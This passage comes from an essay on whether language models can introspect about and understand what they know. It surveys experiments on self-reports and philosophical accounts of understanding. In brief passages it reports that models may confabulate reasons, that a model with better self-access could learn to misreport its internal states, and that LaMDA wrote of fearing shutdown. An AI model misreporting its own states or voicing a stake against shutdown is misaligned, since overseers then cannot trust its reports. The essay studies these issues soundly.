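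Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation explain their choice using a common-sense theory of why someone would choose stockings, such as for their knit or weave, rather than by observing what caused it. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea more directly. Students judged a job applicant after reading a file in which the researchers varied details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would affect someone's judgments. The guesses closely matched the students' own reports, and both were mostly wrong, except about judgments of the applicant's intelligence. So the students seemed to know no more about their own reasons than a stranger would.

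Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these experiments set too high a standard. Researchers discover the effect of spilled coffee by comparing groups of students who read different files, but each student reads only one. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people in the stockings study probably inspected the pairs from left to right and slightly preferred whichever they had seen last. If so, a woman who said the last pair seemed better made than the one before it might be reporting the immediate cause of her choice, and position would matter only because it affected the order in which she looked.

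These criticisms weaken the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but the comparison with strangers is still useful. If a stranger can describe a person's reasons as accurately as she can, her accuracy is not evidence that she introspected.

### Why models raise a further problem

A language model can learn to imitate the way people describe their minds. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times before making small changes, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account mimicked what human writers say about their work, but they allow that parts of it could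 loosely correspond to something in the network. "Thinking about elephants", for example, might correspond to activity that represents features of elephants.

Developers' further training can also shape what models say about themselves, as Lyre suspected when ChatGPT told him that it lacked true comprehension. When he asked in the same set of conversations whether training on so much text might have given it some understanding of the world, it now granted that it had "an understanding of many topics" but denied that this was true understanding. Lyre cites Terrence Sejnowski's suggestion that language models mirror the people who question them. If so, a sceptical interviewer and an enthusiastic one could get different reports from the same model.

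A model's statement "I do not truly understand" is just as suspect as "I understand", because training may have rewarded either one. People also learn to be modest, and a polite pupil may say he barely follows a proof he could teach. But his teacher knows something about how pupils learn to say such things, and can ask his classmates what he says outside class. It can be harder to learn why a commercial model says what it does, because its developer may not disclose which responses it rewarded.

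### The test for privileged access

Researchers can test whether a model has privileged access to its own states by checking whether it predicts them better than another model does from the same evidence. The result depends heavily on which other model they choose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A answers 700 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly. Before each question, it predicts whether it will succeed, and 820 of its predictions are correct. Predicting success every time would be correct 700 times. Model C, which another company trained on different text, sees the same questions and A's results on earlier ones. It predicts A's result correctly on 730 questions, so A seems to have much better information about its own abilities than C does.

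Suppose researchers add model B, which has the same design and training text as A but started from different random numbers. Given the same evidence as C, B makes 815 correct predictions about A. A's lead over B is only 5 questions, compared with 90 over C, and could easily be due to chance. A probably did better than C because the same questions are hard for A and B, not because A could introspect. If B had made only 740 correct predictions, A's lead of 80 would be good evidence that A was using information about itself that B did not have.

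Even if B does equally well, A's predictions might still be useful to a chemist, because A's are right 82% of the time and could help her decide which answers to check. Privileged access is only one way a report might come to be accurate.

### Asking models about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied a test of this kind to 21 openly available models, the largest of which had 405 billion adjustable numbers. They chose grammar because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can find out which of two sentences it favours without asking it. For a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct measure of its preference is:

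ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Here P(S₁) and P(S₂) are the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and a positive result means that the first has the higher probability. The researchers also asked the model directly, for example which sentence was better English. They calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities the model gave to the answers "1" and "2". When a question showed both sentences, they asked it with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any bias towards answering "1".

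If a model can introspect about its knowledge of grammar, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model. The researchers could test this because some of their models differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They started with 1,048 pairs of sentences and analysed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs would not have distinguished the models.

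All the models identified the grammatical sentence better than chance, whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned. But the two measures were only weakly related, and even within a single model the average correlation never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. After allowing for how similar two models were, the researchers found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than another model's.

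A second experiment gave the same result. Models chose the better next word for 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, news articles, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and the random sequences have no correct continuation, so two models could not agree on them just because both had found the right answer.

Song and colleagues could test only models whose probabilities they could inspect, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Their results still show why a correct answer about English should not count as introspection. A model that correctly labels "The cats sleeps" as ungrammatical shows some knowledge of English, but it could do so without using the probabilities that govern its own writing.

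### Working it out from the output

Comșa and Shanahan set a lower standard. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their example is a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Users can change it for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the current value in training.

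When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro outright about its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. With the temperature at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" that stampeded "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". They offer these as examples of what can happen and did not measure how often the model was right.

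The self-report meets their definition, since the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the judgment. But the model inferred the temperature from the sentence, as any reader could have done. Such self-observation may be useful, especially if a model can examine a draft before replying, but it gives an examiner who has the same draft no extra evidence about whether the model understands its subject.

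### Putting a thought into the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires more. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and says that a report demonstrates introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the report must be true.
- Grounding: the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so does not meet this condition.
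- Internality: the state must not influence the report only through the model's earlier words. This rules out the temperature example.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state before it says so. If someone stimulated a network to produce the word "love", it could complete "I am thinking about" with that word without having noticed anything beforehand.

Lindsey tested for grounding by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed. A network processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a rough numerical representation of dust. Next he told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network,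 added the representation to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the thought from what it had just written. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use claimed to notice a thought. Lindsey also injected the same signatures while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so the injections had not simply made it more agreeable.

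Most trials failed. When Lindsey injected the signature for "ocean", one response denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The denial was false, although the concept had affected the output. Success depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

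Another experiment produced a false report by changing a model's internal state. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the signature for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, it was less likely to call the word an accident. In the examples he gives, it said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the signature after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word, even though the reason it gave was as unreliable as the reasons given by the people who chose the stockings.

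These experiments are better evidence of introspection than a fluent description of a creative process. A model could not have learned from its training text which trials contained an injection, so mimicry alone does not explain its successes. The experiments are also compatible with the results on grammar, because a model might detect an unusual event in its network without being able to report its ordinary knowledge of language, just as a walker may feel a stone in her shoe without being able to say how she keeps her balance.

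Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly, and he suspects that several narrow mechanisms produced his results. He could verify that a model had detected and named a concept, but not its further descriptions of how the thought felt. When he injected random patterns at a high strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it reported were probably invented. A model may therefore be able to detect a change without identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task and grades detecting an injection separately from identifying the concept.

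Training after the initial stage of text prediction also had a large effect. Models trained only to predict text often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and overall none of them did better than false alarms would explain. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms. Further training may therefore enable a model to report an injected thought only when there is one, though it can also teach a model to say misleading things about itself. Lindsey tested only Claude models, with one or a few wordings for each experiment, and his success rates may not hold for other models.

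### A correct method that the model did not use

A model's explanation of how it did a simple addition can differ from what happened inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum, while another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

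When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a good explanation of why the answer is 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. The model had learned to add and to explain addition, but nothing in its training had made the explanation describe its own calculation.

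People do something similar. An adult who is asked why 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it as 7 × 10 minus 7 × 2, even though she remembered the answer. Her explanation doesn't describe how she got the answer, but it is still evidence that she understands multiplication. The same is true of the model's account of carrying. An examiner could credit the model with knowing the method, though she should also check whether it can apply the method. She should not treat the account as a description of what the network did.

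### Training models to report on themselves

Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that developers should train models to answer questions about themselves accurately, beginning with questions whose answers researchers can check, such as those about a model's capabilities and internal processes. If the model learned to introspect to answer these, it might also answer reliably when nobody can check, for example about its preferences or whether it is conscious.

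Comșa and Shanahan are sceptical. Even if such a model answered well, researchers might not be able to say what connected its internal states to its reports. A model could also learn a separate set of facts for each kind of question without gaining a general ability to introspect. Its accurate answers about arithmetic skill would then not be evidence that its answers about consciousness were accurate. Reports of understanding are more promising than reports of consciousness, because researchers can usually test them against the model's performance.

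Some research on whether models know their own limits predates the proposal. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' probabilities for answers were fairly well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. They also trained models, with some success, to predict whether they knew an answer. Other researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to express calibrated confidence in words, and its calibration carried over moderately well to unfamiliar kinds of question.

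Such predictions can be useful without being introspective. According to Lindsey, an earlier case study found that a model seemed to use separate mechanisms to recognise whether it knew about a person or thing and to retrieve facts about it. A model might therefore recognise a name but fail to retrieve any facts about its bearer, much like Wittgenstein's man who keeps exclaiming "Now I have it!" Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to generate several answers to the same question and compare them. If they disagree, the model should report that it is unsure, but an outsider could make the same comparison.

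In 2024, Felix Binder, Perez, Long and others followed up the proposal by training models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer would be. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about it did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. Song and colleagues add that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were, so a model might have predicted itself best because the other models were less similar to it. Their own study does not refute Binder's result, however, because they did not train models to predict themselves.

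In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked some behaviours, such as writing insecure code, to the words that describe them.

A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) makes that explanation less likely in at least one case. They trained two OpenAI models to choose between options according to randomly chosen weights on the options' features. A model might learn, for instance, to give four times as much weight to a flat's ceiling height as to its distance from a station. Although ordinary text would not reveal those weights, the models could report them fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. This is some of the best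 support for Perez and Long's approach. But these reports describe preferences, and a model that accurately reports how it weighs a flat's features may still understand very little about flats.

### From internal states to understanding

None of these experiments has yet shown that we can rely on a model when it says that it understands a subject. A model could detect the concept "ocean" in its own network and still know almost nothing about oceans. A report can be true, grounded and introspective but describe a state other than understanding, so it is evidence of understanding only if it varies with how well the model understands the subject.

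Researchers could test whether self-reports of understanding can be trusted by using games they had invented. They could train one copy of a model on a game's rules and on well-played examples until it played well. They could train another copy only on talk about the game, such as its history and praise for famous moves, so that both copies could discuss it fluently. They would not train either copy in what to say about its own understanding. They would ask each copy how well it understood the game, then test it on new positions. They would repeat the experiment with many games and different wordings of the question.

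The reports would be usable evidence if the copies that learned to play reported much better understanding than the others, and partial learners gave intermediate reports that matched their results. The reports should also continue to match ability after researchers change the network. If they disabled the part that chose good moves and the copy still reported that it understood the game, its report would be out of date. If the report changed before the copy had received any evidence that it was playing badly, that would suggest that the report depended on the ability itself.

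To find out whether introspection was responsible, researchers would need to add the test for privileged access and compare each copy's reports with a near twin's predictions. But they could use the reports even if the twin's predictions were just as accurate.

The researchers could calibrate the reports only against a measure of understanding they already accepted, so somebody would still have to decide what the examination should contain. If a report later conflicted with a thorough examination, the researchers would have little reason to believe the report. Such reports would be useful mainly in cases nobody had time to examine, where a reliable "I don't understand this" could warn a user to check the answer.

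Even if a model's reports of understanding matched its actual understanding, the match might not last. Customers prefer confident products, so developers could come to reward models for reporting that they understood. Models would then report understanding more often without understanding any better. Lindsey warns of a more serious possibility, that a model with better access to its own states could also learn to misreport them. He suggests that researchers who study the insides of networks may increasingly have to check whether models' reports about themselves are true.

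## Whether a machine can be held to a community's standards

If we cannot tell from a model's reports whether it understands, we could judge it by standards that a community shares, as a teacher judges a pupil. Starting from the same remarks by Wittgenstein, some philosophers accept such standards for people but think they do not apply to machines at all, while others think a machine could meet them.

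### Wittgenstein's remarks on machines

In §360 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein's imagined opponent protests that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein replies that this is not an empirical statement. He says that we speak of thinking only in the case of human beings and what is like them, though we also say that dolls think, and no doubt spirits too. He advises us to look at the word "think" as a tool.

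The remark leaves open how much like a human being a thing must be, and in what respects. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes a similar passage from the Blue Book. There Wittgenstein says that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. The trouble is not that nobody has built a thinking machine yet. But in a notebook entry from 1931, he wrote that he could easily imagine a machine that behaved in every detail like a person in pain, and he was willing to call another person's body a machine that has pains. So he does not seem to rule anything out because of what it is made of.

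Wittgenstein's remarks on calculation suggest a different requirement. In the posthumous *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines that one came into existence by accident, and that an animal walks over its keys and makes it produce the product of 25 and 20. The answer is right, but he thinks it essential to mathematics that its signs also have a use outside mathematics. People use numbers to count sheep and split bills, but nobody has ever used this machine's signs for anything.

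Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates a copy of part of England in the middle of a wilderness. The copy lasts for two minutes, and one man in it does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say this man is calculating, since we could imagine a past and a future for those two minutes that would make us describe what he did quite differently.

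The two-minute man has a human body and behaves as we do, but he has no past. In *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot credits Wittgenstein as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. On this reading, a machine might be intelligent if it had acquired its abilities in the right way. Turing's idea was that it might acquire them through education. His proposed "child machine", as Proudfoot (2017) describes it, would start with very few abilities. People would educate it until it reacted reliably to certain commands, and it would have to learn initiative as well as discipline.

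Stuart Shanker reads Wittgenstein more restrictively. Nyiri quotes him as saying that "the concept of consciousness simply cannot be applied to a machine", not merely that computers lack consciousness. If the same is true of understanding, no advance in engineering could make the concept apply.

Proudfoot rejects the view that Wittgenstein was hostile to artificial intelligence, as well as the older view that he was a behaviourist. In *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025), she points to his "reading machines", such as the pianola, which turns holes in a paper roll into sounds. He was willing to say that a pianola reads, and noted that it can read any roll of the right kind, not only certain tunes. He therefore had no general objection to applying words like "read" to machines. But we can learn little about understanding from the example, because in §156 he had excluded understanding what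 one reads from what he meant by "reading".

Shanker's reading also has to allow for changes in how people talk. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and many people now do. This change would largely settle the question if §360 merely recorded our habits of speech. But children have always said that their dolls think, and nobody takes this as evidence about dolls. We need to know whether people use "think" in the same way for a model as for a person.

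### Attributing understanding because it is useful

We use the word "understand" partly to predict what people will do. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) build their account on this use, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. In their view, when we say that someone understands, we attribute an unobservable mental state to her because of how she behaves, which lets us predict her behaviour while ignoring the complicated biology. They ask when it would be reasonable to treat language models the same way, given how the models behave and what part they play in society.

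Suppose a solicitor thinks of a model as understanding tenancy law. She will expect it to notice when a lease has no notice period, even if the lease is oddly worded. If she is usually right, attributing understanding to it is useful, because she could never have made that prediction by studying the model's billions of parameters. But if the model notices the omission only when certain stock phrases appear, the attribution is a bad one, and she will predict its behaviour better by thinking of it as a phrase-matcher.

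Van Dijk and colleagues also warn against judging a model by a single answer. They recommend asking it the same question several times, in several wordings, and recording how confident it was in its wrong answers. They do not claim that current models can think.

This account follows Wittgenstein's advice to treat the word as a tool but, unlike him, makes understanding a hidden state behind the behaviour. *Asymmetric Communication* raises a more serious objection, that a useful way of talking may not be true. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer is convenient, and harmless unless someone concludes that thermostats have desires. A pragmatist can answer that talk about people's minds is also justified only by its usefulness. But whether the model understands then depends on who is asking. An engineer who can predict the model's behaviour from its code would have no reason to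 say that it understands tenancy law, while the solicitor would have a good reason to say so of the same model.

### Gubelmann's two conditions

Gubelmann, in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, sets conditions for understanding that do not depend on who is asking. On this account, a system understands a language if it performs genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people do and can adapt to new inputs and new tasks.

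He takes the idea of a genuinely linguistic task from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" succeeds if it gets a banana, and we can describe this success without mentioning language. A translation succeeds only if it is correct, and we cannot explain what makes it correct without mentioning language.

The flexibility requirement is meant to exclude learning by heart. Few of us would say that a program understands Chinese if it translates Chinese into English perfectly but produces gibberish in the other direction and cannot answer simple questions about a Chinese text. Gubelmann allows a system some training before it takes on a new task, since a human translator might need practice too. But the system has to work out how to do the task without someone writing the rules for it.

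In December 2022, Gubelmann concluded that existing systems did not yet understand language, though they were close. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the best systems related to BERT scored 91.3, compared with 87.1 for people. But BERT itself filled the gaps in "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with almost the same words, a mistake no competent speaker would keep making. It also needed extra training for each kind of task, while most adults can switch from joking to arguing without any. Gubelmann thought this need for extra training was the stronger reason not to say yet that the systems understood language, but he expected similar systems to overcome both problems.

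Today's chatbots can translate, joke and argue within one conversation, and they seldom misread a simple "not". By Gubelmann's conditions, many of them probably understand ordinary language, though their abilities are uneven enough to leave room for argument about particular tasks. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, and points out that we say young children understand language even though they often miss irony.

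Gubelmann does not require the system to have experiences, needs or desires, or to decide which tasks are worth doing. He cites the pupil in Wittgenstein's example, who follows the rule if he continues the series correctly, whatever representation he uses. But in a footnote he acknowledges that most Wittgenstein scholars may disagree, because their idea of understanding includes a kind of normativity that for practical purposes only humans can have. He names Shanker as an example. Gubelmann's favourable view of machines depends on leaving that requirement out.

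### Patterns of human use

Gubelmann thinks words get their meaning from a community's practices. Durt, Froese and Fuchs agree in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, but they still deny that language models understand.

They asked GPT-3 a survey question about the Covid pandemic that invited people to describe any strange experiences. It wrote that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They argue that we don't need to suppose it had felt or understood anything, because a great many people have written about their lives in similar words. Much of the meaning of those words lies in the patterns of their use, so a model that recombines the patterns will produce text that makes sense to readers.

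They compare a language to a glove that hands have shaped over time and that now guides any hand that slips into it. In their comparison, a model's output is the movement of an empty glove under electronic control, though to us it looks as if a living hand were inside.

The case of Google's LaMDA model is a good argument against inferring understanding or feeling from fluency alone. A Google engineer came to believe the model was sentient after it wrote of "a very deep fear of being shut down". But people have been writing about computers with that fear since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so LaMDA could have picked up the sentiment from their writing.

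The argument is weaker against Gubelmann. Durt and colleagues admit that human speakers also take over patterns from their community. They compare both human and machine writing to making a collage, and they think people repeat clichés far more often than we like to believe. So the origin of the patterns cannot be what separates us from the models. Explaining how someone acquired an ability also does not show that he lacks it. The teacher's drill can explain the pupil's success with the number series, but the pupil still understands the series.

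For Durt and colleagues, the real difference is that people use words as part of their lives, and written text records only some of that use. It is a separate question whether conversation would ever reveal that a system lacks the rest. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. They claimed that it would fail when the other islander asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it could not connect the words to real things. Gubelmann replies that the octopus would do very well if it had also listened to a survival expert who drove off bears every day and reported her methods by telegraph.

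This convincingly answers a claim about what the octopus could do. But Durt and colleagues would deny that a model understands even when people cannot detect its failures, which they expect to happen often. Better test scores will therefore not resolve their disagreement with Gubelmann.

### Assessing a speaker and holding it answerable

Everyone in this dispute agrees that people can judge a model's output correct or incorrect. They disagree about whether speakers must also be *answerable* for what they say before they can understand. Speakers are answerable for a claim if others can ask them to justify it, hold them to what follows from it, and make them bear the consequences if they were wrong.

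*Asymmetric Communication* holds that a system can produce the outputs a rule requires without following the rule. A river that flows north does what the order "Go north" requires, but it is not obeying the order. According to the paper, in every exchange between a person and a language model, only the person judges whether the output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it counts as a move in the conversation only if a person takes it up. The output can therefore be wrong without the model having made a mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. Greater capability would not change any of this, but it would make people more likely to forget it.

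The paper relies partly on Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what it should do next. But this argument also applies to an isolated child, so it does not distinguish models from people. Models are also not isolated, because people question and correct them all day. The paper's case therefore depends on its further claim that models do not take part in a practice of mutual assessment.

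In one experiment, groups of interacting models settled on shared conventions. The paper defends its claim partly by treating these conventions as mere patterns until people accept them as norms. But two castaways who agree on a name for a local fish already have a convention, whether or not a third person approves it. Anyone who treats the models differently has to explain why, and can't simply answer that no human has accepted the models' conventions, because the need for human acceptance is what is in dispute.

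The paper says that participation is a position and not a capability, so no behaviour could prove that a model has it. That is coherent, since you cannot show that you are a club's treasurer by being good at sums. But the paper may no longer be talking about understanding. A three-year-old understands "cup" long before anyone holds her to what she says. A company is answerable for its contracts and can lose money and reputation over them, but it would be strange to say that it understands a contract nobody there has read.

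A defender can reply that adults correct the child as someone who will later answer for herself, and that a company can answer only through its staff. This is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from being answerable now to having learned words from people who corrected the speaker as a future member of their community. That is close to the history that Proudfoot finds in Wittgenstein.

### Whether a community could admit a machine

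Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, discuss whether AI systems might become members of the scientific community. They think that present systems do not answer to professional norms, stake no reputation on their claims and cannot be sanctioned as members are, although their developers can be held to account. Heidari and Mohseni do not treat this as permanent, because communities grant both membership and responsibility, and have granted them on different terms in the past. In their view, if AI systems one day answered for their claims as scientists do, the community could hardly refuse to admit them or to hold them responsible.

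*Asymmetric Communication* allows that new institutions might give a machine some standing, but it holds that a machine cannot gain standing merely by becoming more capable.

It does not follow that new institutions could give a machine understanding. In 1902 the Royal Society turned down Hertha Ayrton, an authority on the electric arc, because she was a married woman, and it elected no women until 1945. Nobody supposes that admission would have improved her understanding of arcs. A defender of answerability can rightly reply that she was already answerable, since she published her results and defended them before other engineers. But those engineers had reason to take her claims seriously because she understood the subject, so her understanding can hardly have consisted in her standing among them.

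Heidari and Mohseni also do not treat community membership as a condition for understanding. They consider a case in which an AI understands the world and no human does, and they object that people would then control nature without understanding it. They want accountable humans to direct science, but someone could agree with that and still think the AI understood more than any human.

### A correction that does not last

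Suppose a woman asks a model whether 1900 was a leap year. It answers yes, because 1900 is divisible by 4. She explains that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and the model withdraws its answer. When she tests it on 1800 and 2000, it correctly answers that only 2000 was a leap year. The next day she starts a new conversation, asks about 1900 again and gets the same wrong answer as before.

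During a conversation, the model's input includes the earlier messages, so her correction can affect what it says next. But the correction does not change the numbers set in training, and the new conversation starts without it.

The model's thanks are poor evidence that it understood. Durt and colleagues could point out that people write such things whenever someone corrects them. Its answers about 1800 and 2000 are better evidence, because it had to apply the rule to years she had not mentioned. She could learn more by telling it, falsely, that 2000 was not a leap year. If the model agrees, its retraction about 1900 is weak evidence too, since it would apparently have agreed to anything. If it objects that 2000 is divisible by 400, it probably changed its first answer because of the reason she gave.

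Suppose it passes this test too. Gubelmann could say that the model can use the rule while her explanation is part of its input, but that we cannot rely on the trained model to use it without that explanation. Van Dijk and colleagues would consider what each description should have led her to expect. "It can apply the rule when someone reminds it" would not have misled her about what the model would do the next morning, as "It understands leap years" would have.

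*Asymmetric Communication* implies that the model never really retracted anything. When a person withdraws a claim, she takes on an obligation not to repeat it without a new reason, and on this view the model took on none. This describes something the other accounts leave out. If a colleague behaved like the model, the woman would complain that he was unreliable, not only that he was ignorant about the calendar.

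But someone can be unreliable in this way and still understand. Consider a man who can no longer form lasting memories because of a brain injury. He gets 1900 wrong, follows the explanation, works out 1800 and 2000 for himself and has forgotten it all by morning. We would say he understood the rule yesterday, though we should not rely on his promise to remember it. Someone might object that he learned to talk and calculate among other people before his injury, and that we judge him in light of that past. If so, the model falls short because it lacks such a past, and a better memory would not be enough to make up for that.

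### Memory, sanctions and something to lose

Memory is the easiest of these to provide. Developers already build models into software that stores information for later use. If the woman's product had saved her correction and added it to the next day's input, she would probably have got the right answer, but other customers might not have. Developers could also train the model further until it gave everyone the right answer.

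Gubelmann would rate the model higher after either change, because he judges it by what it can do. Neither change would meet the standard in *Asymmetric Communication*. The second edition of a textbook may correct a mistake in the first, but nobody thinks the book has taken anything back. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because it can apply the rule to a year that no book has listed.

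People can already impose a mild sanction on a model. After a few mistakes like this one, the woman may refuse to accept any date the model gives her unless it shows its working. In Brandom's terms, she has stopped treating it as entitled to such claims. Developers can go further and adjust the model to make a certain kind of answer less likely, which may change its behaviour as effectively as a reprimand would change a person's. But a person can see the point of a reprimand, or dispute it, and adjusting a network does not require the model to do either. We train dogs by rewarding and discouraging them, but we do not think this makes them answerable for what they do.

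A model would be more like a member of the community if its objections could get a correction withdrawn. Models can already produce such objections, and the objections are sometimes right. For now, though, an objection has an effect only if the people who receive it choose to act on it.

Nobody has shown that current systems have anything to lose, and Gubelmann grants that computer programs have no needs or desires. When a model gives bad advice, its developer may lose customers, and the people who relied on it may lose money. A surveyor can be sued for wrong figures, which gives her a reason to check them that a model lacks. This difference is a good reason to be careful about taking a model's word. But a retired mathematician with no career left to damage understands the leap-year rule as well as she ever did. Having something to lose makes people more careful and may make them more trustworthy,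 but it does not seem to be part of understanding a rule.

The requirement of a history is harder to dismiss. Developers correct a model during training, and in that way it resembles Turing's child machine. But a child learns numbers while sharing out sweets and paying for things, and other people correct her when she gets those things wrong. Suppose a model kept a local archive's catalogue for ten years, remembered the staff's corrections, and often persuaded them that they had misdated a letter. Proudfoot's reading of Wittgenstein leaves open whether those ten years would be the right sort of history, but on Shanker's reading they could not help, because the model would still be a machine.

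## Whether judging by performance avoids the problems of self-report

People who judge an AI system by its performance don't have to believe anything it says about itself, just as a driving examiner doesn't have to consider how ready a candidate felt. Their verdict doesn't depend on whether developers trained the system to sound modest or boastful, or on whether it can introspect at all.

But someone who wants to know whether a candidate understands, and not only whether she gets things right, will usually ask her to explain. This can bring self-reports back into the test.

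### Two ways to ask why

Suppose a language model recommends giving up a rook in a game of chess, and a player asks why the move is good. The model replies that if the enemy king takes the rook, the king will be too far away to stop a pawn from becoming a queen. The player can check this by playing out the position. Whether the explanation is correct depends on the position, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

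If she asks how the model found the move, it may reply that it looked at all the checks and then noticed the pawn. She cannot check this against the chessboard, because it is a claim about the model's own reasoning. She has no more reason to believe it than to believe Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. To treat the reply as introspection, she would need something like the test for privileged access.

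"Why did you say that?" can be a request for a justification or for a cause. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, observes that researchers usually treat a system's response as a symptom of an inner state, whereas in ordinary life we treat it as a signal, by which a speaker takes on a commitment that others may challenge. If a bank's computer refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know the reason and who will take responsibility if the reason is a bad one. If the stated reason is that her income is too low, she can check her income against the bank's rules. If it is too low, the refusal is justified, even though the system may have refused her because of her postcode.

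The bank can investigate this without asking the system about itself. It can resubmit the application with a different postcode and the same income, then with the original postcode and a higher income, and see which change reverses the decision. Questions about what a system would do can often replace questions about its reasoning. The replacement is imperfect, because two different processes may respond identically to every change the bank tries.

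Explanations of the subject are still worth asking for. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) treat the ability to explain as an indicator of understanding, along with accurate prediction, success on hard cases, good answers to "what if" questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern, but they hold that understanding does not consist in any of these. An examiner who relied on explanation alone would pass a candidate who explained the subject fluently but showed none of the other indicators.

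### Physicists as judges

The sociologist Harry Collins developed a test in which members of a community do the judging. He calls it an imitation game, after the parlour game on which Turing based his test. A judge asks two hidden people open-ended questions. One of them belongs to a group and the other is pretending to, and the judge tries to tell from their answers which is which.

Collins wanted to know how much of a field someone could understand through conversation. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and for about a decade from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) admits that he could not do a calculation, help to build a detector or contribute to a paper. He claimed to have "interactional expertise", enough fluency in the specialists' language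 to make sound technical judgments without the "contributory expertise" of people who do the work.

In the first trial, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists then read the pairs of answers, knowing that one of the two people was Collins. Seven said they could not tell which one he was, and two decided that Collins was the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report, said he had "fooled" the panel. Collins insists that it was not a hoax and that he passed because he understood.

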